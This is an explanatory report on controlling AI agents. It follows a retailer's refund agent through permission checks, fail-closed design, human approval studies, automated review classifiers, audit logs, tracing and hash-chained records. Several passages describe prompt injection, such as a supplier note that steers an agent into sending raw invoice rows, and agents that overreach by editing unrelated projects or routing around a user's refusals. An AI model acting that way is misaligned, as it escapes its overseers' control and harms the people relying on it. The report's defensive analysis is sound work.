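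Microsoft's *Architecture* places the boundary at the Python interpreter, the program that runs the agent's code, and notes that other Python agent frameworks have the same boundary. For high-security work, it recommends running each agent in its own container, an isolated environment, with the toolkit inside. This protects the rest of the company's systems from a hijacked agent, but the agent and its rules still share the container.

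How serious this is depends on what the agent can do. The refund agent's model can only propose calls to four tools, so a fraudster who controls its output doesn't automatically control the program that checks it. A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs is much closer to the situation Zou and colleagues have in mind, and the retailer would be unwise to rely on an in-process library alone to enforce the rules on such an agent.

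The evidence for AgentKernel is also much weaker than the argument for it. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to establish how fast and secure it is under realistic workloads. Its guarantees hold only if the agent has no other route to its tools and data, and whoever installs AgentKernel must ensure this. The operating-system part relies on a Linux feature with limited support on Windows and macOS. Zou and colleagues don't present AgentKernel as a rival to Microsoft's toolkit, which could run above it and handle policies while AgentKernel makes them harder to avoid.

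Microsoft has since turned to a related problem: a company's checks tend to be scattered across prompts, application code and policy engines. Microsoft describes the toolkit's Agent Control Specification as a portable file that sets out where, when and how to apply policies, whatever framework the agent uses.

### What separating duties gains and costs

Accountants have long required that the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. Jing applied this principle to agents that run commands on a computer, splitting the work among four roles:

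1. A planner drafts an action.
2. A policy gate allows it, denies it or asks a person.
3. An executor confirms that the approval is valid and unused, then runs the action.
4. An auditor regularly reviews the records.

The planner can describe an action in named fields, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a free-text command. Each approval covers one exact version of the file to be run and works only once.

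Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to change or reuse something after approval, and 32 deliberate faults. The table shows four versions. Its attack column leaves out five disguised commands that could never have run.

| Version | Disguised attacks allowed | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
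| Gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for the last large gain in security, but also for all the lost work, because it refused six of the 54 normal tasks. Jing traces these refusals to a mismatch between two lists. The gate allowed agents to write to a temporary folder, while the sandbox confined them to their working folder. Some of the refusals may therefore be avoidable. Jing recommends aligning the lists but did not test whether a wider sandbox would also let more attacks through.

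In a separate comparison, adding only the executor's last-minute check of the file raised the block rate for changes and reused approvals from 61.3% to 90.3%, while the rate for disguised attacks stayed the same. For refunds, a commit-time check serves the same purpose.

The 7.7% figure is tentative because it comes from a simulation of the sandbox's behaviour, run by one researcher on a single Windows computer. When Jing ran some of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be assessed took effect, or 7.6%. The close match is partly luck, because none of those five were among the five the simulation had predicted. A more convincing test compared the same attacks with the real sandbox on and off. In 45 of the 88 usable pairs, the sandbox stopped an attack that ran without it, and in no pair did an attack run only with the sandbox on.

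The full system also had a false-allow rate of 23% for dangerous operations. Jing again counts "ask" as permission, so a careful reviewer might have stopped some of these operations. The percentages come from commands on a computer, so they are weak evidence of how often a refund agent would be misused.

### When the check itself stops working

Suppose the retailer's policy decision point goes offline. If the refund system fails closed, it refuses any payment it can't check. Everyone, including the customer with the £38 kettle, has to wait until the service returns or a member of staff takes over. If the system fails open, it pays without checking. The kettle customer gets the money at once, but so does somebody asking for £380 or for a refund to a different card. The £3,000 daily limit may also stop working if the offline service was keeping the running total.

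Microsoft's policy engine fails closed, meaning it blocks the action after any error, and no setting changes this. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), the record of that design decision, explains that anyone able to cause errors could otherwise escape every rule. As a result, a badly written rule blocks legitimate actions until somebody fixes it. Microsoft accepts this because people notice blocked work quickly but may not notice actions that wrongly go ahead.

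That is often true, but Jing found an exception in which a programming error made the gate refuse every request of two kinds, and in the overall results the system just looked stricter. A design review had caught none of the four defects Jing found. A retailer that fails closed should therefore also track how many refunds it refuses and investigate a sudden rise.

Failing closed on errors doesn't protect against missing rules. If a developer installs Microsoft's toolkit but forgets to load a policy, the engine allows everything, because it doesn't treat a missing policy as an error. Microsoft warns that the dashboard may still show such an agent as governed. For live systems, it recommends a strict mode that denies any action not explicitly allowed by a rule.

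Defaults also vary between products. When Oathpost can't get a decision, it lets the action proceed and raises an alert, even for agents whose rules it is supposed to enforce, unless an administrator chooses otherwise. Shaw found a fault that in certain cases stopped one of its checkpoints from consulting the decision point. The system refused those actions when set to fail closed, but kept no record of a decision. When it was set to fail open, the checkpoint didn't stop them, and the only sign was a rising count of missing records.

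The retailer can choose a different setting for each kind of action. Letting the agent look up a courier's public tracking page when the permission check can't be completed does little harm, but payments should fail closed. The retailer could queue refunds to reduce the effect on customers, as long as the system checks each one again before paying it.

The setting is also worth testing before launch, by switching off the decision point in a test copy and requesting a £380 refund. Jing's system was designed to fail closed, but did so in only 87.5% of the tests with deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file or a log it couldn't write to.

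## When should an agent have to ask a person?

A customer service supervisor has to approve the £380 refund for an espresso machine, and someone will also have to approve the invoice agent's large or unusual payments. A shared approval service needs rules for when to interrupt a person, what to show them, how long an approval lasts and what happens if nobody answers. Each department then only has to choose its own limits and reviewers.

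A request could look like this:

```
ACTION        Refund £380 to the card that paid for order 90562
WHY ASKED     Refunds on this order would exceed £50
CASE          Customer reports a faulty espresso machine
EVIDENCE      Courier scan, two photographs, no earlier refunds
UNDO          Difficult once the customer has the money
REVIEWER      Customer service supervisor
IF APPROVED   This payment only, once, before 5 pm today
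IF NO ANSWER  No payment; the request goes to the duty manager
```

As with permission checks, the request should take the amount, card and order from the tool call and the retailer's records, not from the agent's description. But an accurate request is useful only if the supervisor reads it.

### Do reviewers stop paying attention?

Approval fatigue occurs when reviewers get so many requests that they check each one less carefully. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which may ask for approval dozens of times in a session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

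Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown a clearly dangerous command in an approval prompt partway through a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The decline fits approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through faster from the start.

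*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect over months. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code for public projects on GitHub, and divided their 11,429 reviews into ten levels by the reviewer's experience at the time. The approval rate rose from 27.9% at the lowest level to 42.4% at the highest, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

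Better code could explain much of the rise in approval of agents' work. Developers updated the agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They suspect habituation because approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, the proposed changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. But reviewers gained experience as time passed, so the data can only partly separate the two effects. Changes of the same size can also contain fewer mistakes, and if agents improved while human programmers didn't, approval would rise only for agents.

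The reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which Yu and colleagues read as a sign of less inspection. Reviewers did become more approving, but they also have less to comment on when the code is good, so the study can't show that they became careless.

Other people avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the action; six involved both. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures, so these counts don't show how often agents cause harm.

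Practitioners report the same habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported by volunteers, and the last is probably too low.

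### What the reviewer sees

A request can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the retailer's invoice agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

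Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 for each. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
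| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last version shows the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, but not whether this breaks the rules.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Whether stating the consequence helped further is uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The statement also depends on software that tracks where each file came from. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

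Twelve decisions are too few to test fatigue, and a supervisor who expects nearly every request to be genuine may be less alert than these volunteers. Better prompts also take longer to review. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests a day would take a supervisor about 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short descriptions. The retailer can use better prompts only if it sends fewer requests.

The reviewer also needs to see the original task, because an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than anyone asked. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project. The agent changed other projects too. Another practitioner gave an agent full permission and found that it sometimes created extra files and edited the project's introductory document.

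In the survey, 67.3% of respondents said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. But people can only refuse requests they see, and an agent may not have to ask before taking an action it's already permitted to take. For example, if a customer complains about a kettle, the refund agent could also refund a £9 mug from the same order without breaking any rule in its boundary definition. The retailer could prevent this by limiting each task to a particular item, or by having the agent ask a person before it refunds an item the customer didn't complain about.

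### Can users decide in advance?

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). The commercial agents tended to either prompt users often or rely on automated review that users couldn't inspect or control. In ChatGPT's chat mode, for example, users had to approve every action covered by a permission policy and couldn't do so in advance. Some of the proposed systems instead let users answer "always", "once" or "never", so one answer can settle future decisions.

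An experiment from August 2026 suggests that people often don't use this opportunity. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other seven overreached, such as buying a $25 lounge pass.

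The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. Participants in the third group started by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
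|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

Most of the required work went ahead in all three groups. The rate was 94.1% when users had to approve every action and 96.9% with automated review, and Yan reports that it also remained high under users' own rules. Those rules appeared to save 13 seconds compared with approving every action, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

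The rules blocked less overreach mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved what the assistant asked for. They approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Automated review had a similar weakness, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved every one that went ahead.

When a prompt appeared for an overreach action, people with their own rules approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people asked to approve every action. People who chose "never" for a category got no prompts in it, so the people still answering were more permissive. The experiment therefore can't show whether setting a rule made people feel protected.

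Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone. The main result was similar without the later recruits. The gap between users' own rules and automated review is less certain, because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No real money or data was at stake. The four categories were also broad. A single rule for spending had to cover both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so "ask" was often a reasonable choice.

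A retailer's staff would have more specific rules and more practice. Even so, an "ask" rule is only as safe as the judgment of the person who answers, and a department that uses it for every difficult case will still have to decide those cases later.

### Four ways to ask less often

**Reusable consent** lets one approval cover similar actions later. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents ConLeash, which reuses an approval only while the tool and its inputs stay within set limits. The paper's user study had 16 participants, too few to establish how well people choose those limits. The retailer's temporary exception for the recalled kettle is an example of reusable consent, since one approval replaces hundreds.

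Users can give an agent consent that is too broad. Anthropic found that nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any program to run. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and a tired user may confirm the proposed rule just as quickly. The retailer would do better to check whether the approved refunds were correct before automating similar ones.

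**Approval of a whole plan** replaces many small questions with one larger one. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans. It doesn't show that they catch more dangers, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. A plan can't anticipate everything an agent will discover. If a supervisor approves a plan to refund 212 buyers of a recalled kettle, the system still has to check each payment against the list of buyers and ask again about anything outside it.

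**Automated review** gives routine decisions to another model. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a classifier examines the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, because they might persuade it to approve something harmful. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

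In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Different kinds of users and tasks may account for some of that gap, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. In earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went too far. Because it makes such errors, automated review can't replace a careful person where a mistake would do serious damage.

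**Asking only before irreversible acts** lets the user review the rest later. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. It asks the user before any access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key, and saves the answer for that file or folder. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed about the same share of tasks.

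In another 11 tasks, ordinary-looking commands secretly deleted or overwrote files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes, leaving the user to catch them in the final review. A program answered the prompts in these tests, so they don't show whether a person would have caught the changes or accepted everything.

The retailer could imitate this by holding each automatic refund for an hour so that staff can cancel it. A payment is harder to recover than a file. A sent email can't be recalled at all, so replies that contain personal data need a check before they are sent.

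These methods work best together. The retailer can let fixed rules decide small refunds, have a model screen the agent's replies, and require a single approval for a planned batch of actions, such as a product recall. The supervisor would then mostly see large refunds and cases that no rule covers.

### How long does a yes last, and what does silence mean?

An approval for one payment can expire the same day, and a commit-time check catches any change before then. Standing consent also needs an end date, and staff need a page where they can see every active approval and withdraw any of them. The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried let users change their permissions later, an option the research proposals largely overlooked.

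If nobody answers a request for approval, the agent should normally treat it as denied. YoloFS denies a request that times out, and Claude Code's auto mode ends the run if it needs a person and has no way to reach one. The retailer can queue an unanswered request, as it would overnight, pass it to the duty manager and tell the customer to expect a delay. The agent can treat silence as approval when an action is easy to reverse. Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it.

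A refusal can leave it unclear what else the agent may do. One practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Similarly, if a supervisor rejects the £380 refund, the refund agent could offer the customer £50 instead, which its rules allow. The supervisor may have meant only that £380 was too much, or that this customer should get nothing. The approval screen therefore needs separate options for rejecting the payment and blocking all refunds on the order.

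### An approval policy in use

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that helps scientists run large computing jobs on shared machines. Its agents can work at three levels. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it makes changes but needs the user's agreement for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

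Under the default policy, agents can read logs and edit files in the user's own project folders without asking, which spares people most of the small questions. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because the agent's own settings are stored there and changing them could loosen its permissions. They must also ask every time they submit a job to the shared machines, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

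In one case, two attempts to reconstruct the Event Horizon Telescope's black hole images failed because required software packages were missing. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the job. The third attempt succeeded less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two messages in the chat.

Thareja and colleagues haven't moved any kind of action to autopilot. They first want evidence that agents can perform it reliably without correction. To collect this evidence, the system records whether the user asked the agent for help after a failed job and whether the next attempt worked. It also asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. They had no answers to analyse when they published, and most users so far have been the developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software.

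## What must be recorded to reconstruct what an agent did?

Suppose that in March the retailer questions a refund the agent paid in December. The model retains nothing from that run, and developers may have changed the agent's prompt, tools and limits since. The retailer can only work out what happened from records it made at the time.

### Metrics, traces and audit logs

A metric is a number measured over time, such as refunds per hour. It can show that something changed but not which customer it affected. Traces and audit logs both describe individual actions, but for different readers.

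| | Metrics | Traces | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Notice a change | Find where a run went wrong | Establish who did what, under which authority |
| Main readers | Operations staff and managers | Developers | Investigators, auditors and outsiders in a dispute |
| Coverage | Totals only | Often a sample of runs | Every payment and other action that matters |
| Suggested retention | A year or more, since numbers take little space | A few weeks | As long as a dispute could arise |

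Traces are a poor substitute for an audit log, even though the two often cover the same events. Traces take up a lot of storage, so developers often keep only some of them. If the retailer kept traces of only one run in ten, most mistaken refunds would be missing from them. Developers may also need to delete or reprocess traces, but nobody should be able to edit the audit log.

The AI company that runs the model is not a reliable backup for these records either. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, reports that OpenAI keeps records of calls to its programming interface for 30 days by default, and keeps none for customers with a zero-retention agreement.

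### A refund paid twice

On 20 December, a customer reports that a £62 coffee grinder arrived broken. The retailer has raised the refund limit to £75 for Christmas, so the agent can pay without approval. In March, an accountant notices that the customer received £124. The audit log has five records of the run, which share these fields:

```
AGENT            refund-agent, run 7204
USER             customer 2207
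AUTHORITY        customer service department, ordinary refunds
POLICY VERSION   refund-agent boundary, version 1.4.0
```

The other fields differ:

| Time | Tool | Arguments | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | read_order | Order 93310 | Allow | One grinder, £62, card ending 4471 |
| 14:02:12 | read_tracking | Order 93310 | Allow | Delivered 18 December |
| 14:02:19 | create_refund | Order 93310, £62, card ending 4471 | Allow | No answer after 30 seconds |
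| 14:02:50 | create_refund | Order 93310, £62, card ending 4471 | Allow | Paid |
| 14:02:53 | send_reply | Customer 2207, message 881 | Allow | Sent |

The payment system made the 14:02:19 payment, but the confirmation never reached the harness. The agent received an error and tried again. The policy decision point should have refused the second attempt, because the boundary definition forbids refunding more than the price paid. But it counted only confirmed payments in its running total, so it treated the order as not yet refunded.

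The retailer can fix this by counting an unanswered payment as paid until the payment system reports otherwise. It can also send both attempts with the same request number, so the payment system recognises the repeat and pays only once.

Each field rules out a different wrong explanation:

| Field | Question it answers | What its absence would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which agent acted, and in which run? | Whether one run paid twice or two runs paid once each |
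| User | Whose request started the run? | Which customer to contact, and whether they have had other double refunds |
| Authority | Who allowed the agent to spend the money? | Whether this was an ordinary refund or part of a product recall |
| Policy version | Which limits applied that day? | That £62 was within the limit |
| Decision | Did the policy check run, and what was the answer? | Whether the check allowed the extra payment or the agent bypassed it |
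| Tool | What kind of action was it? | Whether the agent paid money or only looked something up |
| Arguments | What exactly did the agent request? | That both payments were for the same grinder |
| Result | What came back? | The missing confirmation that led to the retry |
| Time | When did it happen, and in what order? | The 31-second gap, which fits a retry after a 30-second wait |

By March the limit was back at £50, so without a record of the policy version, an investigator might spend days looking for a fault in the approval service.

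When a person has to approve an action, the record also needs to include who reviewed it, what they decided and the exact request they saw. It should include refused actions too, because several refused refunds to unfamiliar cards may be the first sign of an attack.

Even with every field filled in, these records contain only one confirmed payment. The result field shows what the harness received, which is not always what happened. To prove that the customer got the money twice, the retailer needs the payment system's own records.

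### Linking model calls and tool calls

A single refund involves a model run by an AI company, the retailer's order system and a payment system. Each produces its own records, and somebody has to match them up. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for this. It represents each operation as a span, which has a name, a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. All the spans in a run share a trace identifier, and each span also carries the identifier of the one that started it. The grinder refund would form a tree:

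```
invoke_agent refund-agent
├── chat                            (the model chooses a step)
├── execute_tool read_order
├── chat
├── execute_tool read_tracking
├── chat
├── execute_tool create_refund      (no answer)
│   └── payment system: pay £62     (completed)
├── chat
├── execute_tool create_refund      (paid)
│   └── payment system: pay £62     (completed)
├── chat
└── execute_tool send_reply
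```

Because this trace continues into the payment system, it shows both completed payments, which the audit log didn't. A developer who looked at it in December could have found the fault in minutes, but by March the retailer would probably have deleted the trace.

The link works only if the trace identifier travels with each request. For tools that use MCP, a finalized change to the protocol specifies where to put it. The harness writes the identifier in the message's metadata under the name `traceparent`, and the tool's server attaches its own spans to it. Support varies by programming language. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains that the official Ruby library passes the identifier through unchanged but leaves developers to connect it to a tracing system. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, reports that version 2 of the Python package passes on the trace information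 automatically, while version 1 needs patches.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define names for spans and their fields. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an agent span with fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation and the model. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a tool span with fields for the tool's name and an identifier for the call. As of April 2026, neither span had a standard field for the authority behind an action, the policy version or the policy decision, so the retailer would have to add its own fields.

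A tool's arguments and results may contain sensitive information, so they are optional fields that developers must switch on. By default, a trace of the grinder refund would show two calls to `create_refund` but not the amount, order or card.

OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions "Development", and every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed them, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Version 1.37, for instance, renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a saved search for the old name would miss newer records. In June 2026, the project moved the conventions to their own repository. That repository had no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

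Companies are adopting OpenTelemetry's format for agent traces. In October, Anthropic began a public beta that uses it to send traces from the Claude Platform to customers' own monitoring tools (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). Adding the format to a framework that lacks it takes "substantial engineering time", according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code.

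### Which job was the agent doing?

A trace shows which step caused which, but not always whose authority covered each step. Suppose the refund agent is doing two jobs at once: handling ordinary complaints, where it can refund up to £50, and refunding buyers of a recalled kettle, where it can refund up to £65. It pays £60 on an order that includes one of those kettles. The payment was authorised if it was part of the recall job, but not if it was for an ordinary complaint. The recall job may produce hundreds of separate traces, and the courier's log may record only that the refund agent looked up a parcel.

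*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) addresses this question. Mishra and Sharad both work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log analysis software. They define a delegation as lasting authority that a person or service gives an agent. One delegation may cover many runs and tools.

Logs and traces without a delegation field can't, in general, reveal which delegation an action belonged to. For example, an agent with two delegations might carry out six actions in a document store, a chat service and a wiki. Each trace might belong to a different delegation, or one delegation might cover the document store and the other everything else. The recorded events would be identical in both cases. There are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to divide six actions between two delegations so that each has at least one, and the log may contain no evidence of which is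 correct.

The proof is correct but nearly self-evident, since it assumes that the log omits the fact in question. In practice, an order number or a time often makes one answer far more likely. The important questions are how often guesses based on these details fail and how much effort it takes to avoid guessing.

Mishra and Sharad propose recording the delegation when the action happens:

1. A person or service delegates a job, and a gateway between the agent and its tools issues an identifier tied to that person or service.
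2. The gateway adds the identifier to its record of every tool call made for that job.
3. If the agent passes work to another agent, the new delegation gets its own identifier and a link to its parent.
4. The gateway translates each tool's operations into common verbs, such as read, write, share and invoke.
5. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records it as unknown instead of leaving the field blank.

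An investigator can then use one search to find everything done under the kettle recall, including the photo agent's actions. The gateway issues the identifiers itself because a hijacked agent could otherwise attribute its actions to another job. The gateway doesn't need to read prompts or documents, which limits the private data it collects.

The proposed record has seven required fields: time, event, delegation, user, agent, tool and kind of action. The outcome is optional, and there is no field for the arguments, the policy version or the decision. The retailer could use this record to link the grinder refund to the right authority, but couldn't tell from it why the agent paid twice. It would need to keep its own audit record and add the delegation identifier to it.

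Mishra and Sharad tested the idea mainly on synthetic logs, with 10,000 invented users and 100,000 agents. They compared three ways of guessing which actions belong together. The table shows the median share of a delegation's actions that each method found, with the 5th percentile in brackets.

| Type of work | Grouping by trace | Grouping by time | Combining both with other clues |
|---|---|---|---|
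| Parallel tasks in several tools | 6% (3%) | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) |
| Several agents working together | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Repeated attempts after failures | 4% (3%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (100%) |

Grouping by trace clearly fails when one job produces many disconnected traces. The case against the other methods is weaker than the paper suggests. Its discussion attributes the 79% figure to the combined method, but its results table attributes it to grouping by time. The measure also doesn't penalize including another job's actions, so a method that put every action in one group would score 100%. The paper doesn't report how many actions each method wrongly included, which an investigator would also need to know.

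In the experiment, the proposed system necessarily finds 100% of the actions that pass through the gateway, because the correct answers come from that same gateway. The simulation sent about 80% of tool calls through it.

The overhead was small. In a separate test with about 70,000 events from real tool calls, the average record grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the delay stayed below 0.3 milliseconds for 95% of calls. By Mishra and Sharad's own count, typical investigations needed 1 to 3 search steps instead of 6 to 14, though the searches took about as long to run.

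### Can anyone change the log afterwards?

An administrator who made a costly mistake might want to edit the record of it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable under certain conditions. Even a tiny change to a record gives it a completely different hash, or fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record i, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The first record uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and every earlier one.

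Suppose somebody changes the amount in the grinder refund's fourth record from £62 to £26. With invented, shortened hashes, the chain could look like this:

| Record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | 09c7 | 09c7 |
| 3 | e2b8 | e2b8 |
| 4 | 5d13 | 7fa0 |
| 5 | c96e | 31d4 |

If the person edits only the amount, the record no longer matches its stored hash, 5d13, and a routine check detects the mismatch. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also calculate the new hashes, 7fa0 and 31d4, and store those instead. The altered chain is then consistent, so the change can't be detected from the file alone.

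A copy of c96e saved before the edit, somewhere the person can't reach, would reveal the change because it would no longer match the end of the chain. A copy of 5d13 would also work, but a copy of e2b8 would not, because that hash comes before the altered record and doesn't change. The retailer could send the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour. Someone could still alter a record added since the last copy without detection if they did so before the next copy went out, so the interval should be short. Regular copies also help locate the altered record, which must lie between the last copy that matches and the first that doesn't.

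The trusted hash shows that the log has changed, but restoring the original record requires a separate backup. The hash also doesn't prove that a record was true when the system wrote it.

A chained log can't show that an event was never recorded. If a faulty harness pays a refund without writing a record, the remaining records still form a valid chain. The retailer can find such gaps only by comparing the log with another source, such as the payment system's statement. Mishra and Sharad leave tamper-evident storage to other systems, but they note that missing records are informative when every tool call has to pass through the gateway. If the payment system shows a refund that the gateway never recorded, either the gateway failed or the refund bypassed it.

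### What a complete log leaves unsettled

The retailer could add a field for the agent's reasons. After the failed payment, the model might write that the refund hadn't gone through and it would try again, which is probably accurate. But the explanation is also text generated by the model, and it may omit what influenced the action. If a hidden instruction in a complaint led the agent to pay, the agent might still write that the courier's scan supported the refund. Investigators can use stated reasons as leads, but not as proof of the cause.

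Saving what the model read is more useful. Darinor recommends keeping a snapshot of the material given to the model, the source of each part, and a hash of the agent's configuration. An investigator can then rerun the case with and without a suspicious line in the complaint. If the agent usually pays with the line and usually refuses without it, the line probably mattered. This takes many runs because a model can respond differently each time, and it is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model.

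Those snapshots contain customers' names, addresses, photographs and complaints. OpenTelemetry says software should not record prompts and model outputs by default, citing storage costs, regulation and the need to control access separately. For live systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference in the trace.

If a record in a hash-chained audit log includes a customer's address, deleting the address later breaks the chain. The retailer can avoid this with the same arrangement, by keeping the address in a separate store and only a reference and a hash in the log. It can then delete the address without changing the record. The hash should also cover a random value that is stored and deleted with the address. Otherwise, somebody could hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match.

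A log also prevents nothing if nobody reads it. The double refund went unnoticed for three months, although a daily comparison of the log with the payment system would have found it the next morning. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they can use the logs during an attack. The retailer could test whether its own logs are usable by picking a refund at random each month and asking somebody who didn't build the agent to reconstruct it. If that person can't find the policy version or needs two days to get access, the retailer has found the problem before it needs the logs in an incident.

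### Guidance and law

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for what the three US agencies call super intelligence (SI) agents. They define these as systems that take in information and act autonomously towards a specified goal. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It may also apply to companies that deploy them, though a retailer's refund agent is at the edge of its scope. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the guidance focuses particularly on unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.

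The fifth practice is to "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence". The agencies place it in the response stage, but a company can only retain evidence that it was already recording when the incident began. Several other practices help produce that evidence or make it usable:

- sending any necessary network access through a monitored gateway
- monitoring for unexpected activity, and checking and securing the monitors themselves
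- setting up a channel for reports from affected outsiders
- running drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting

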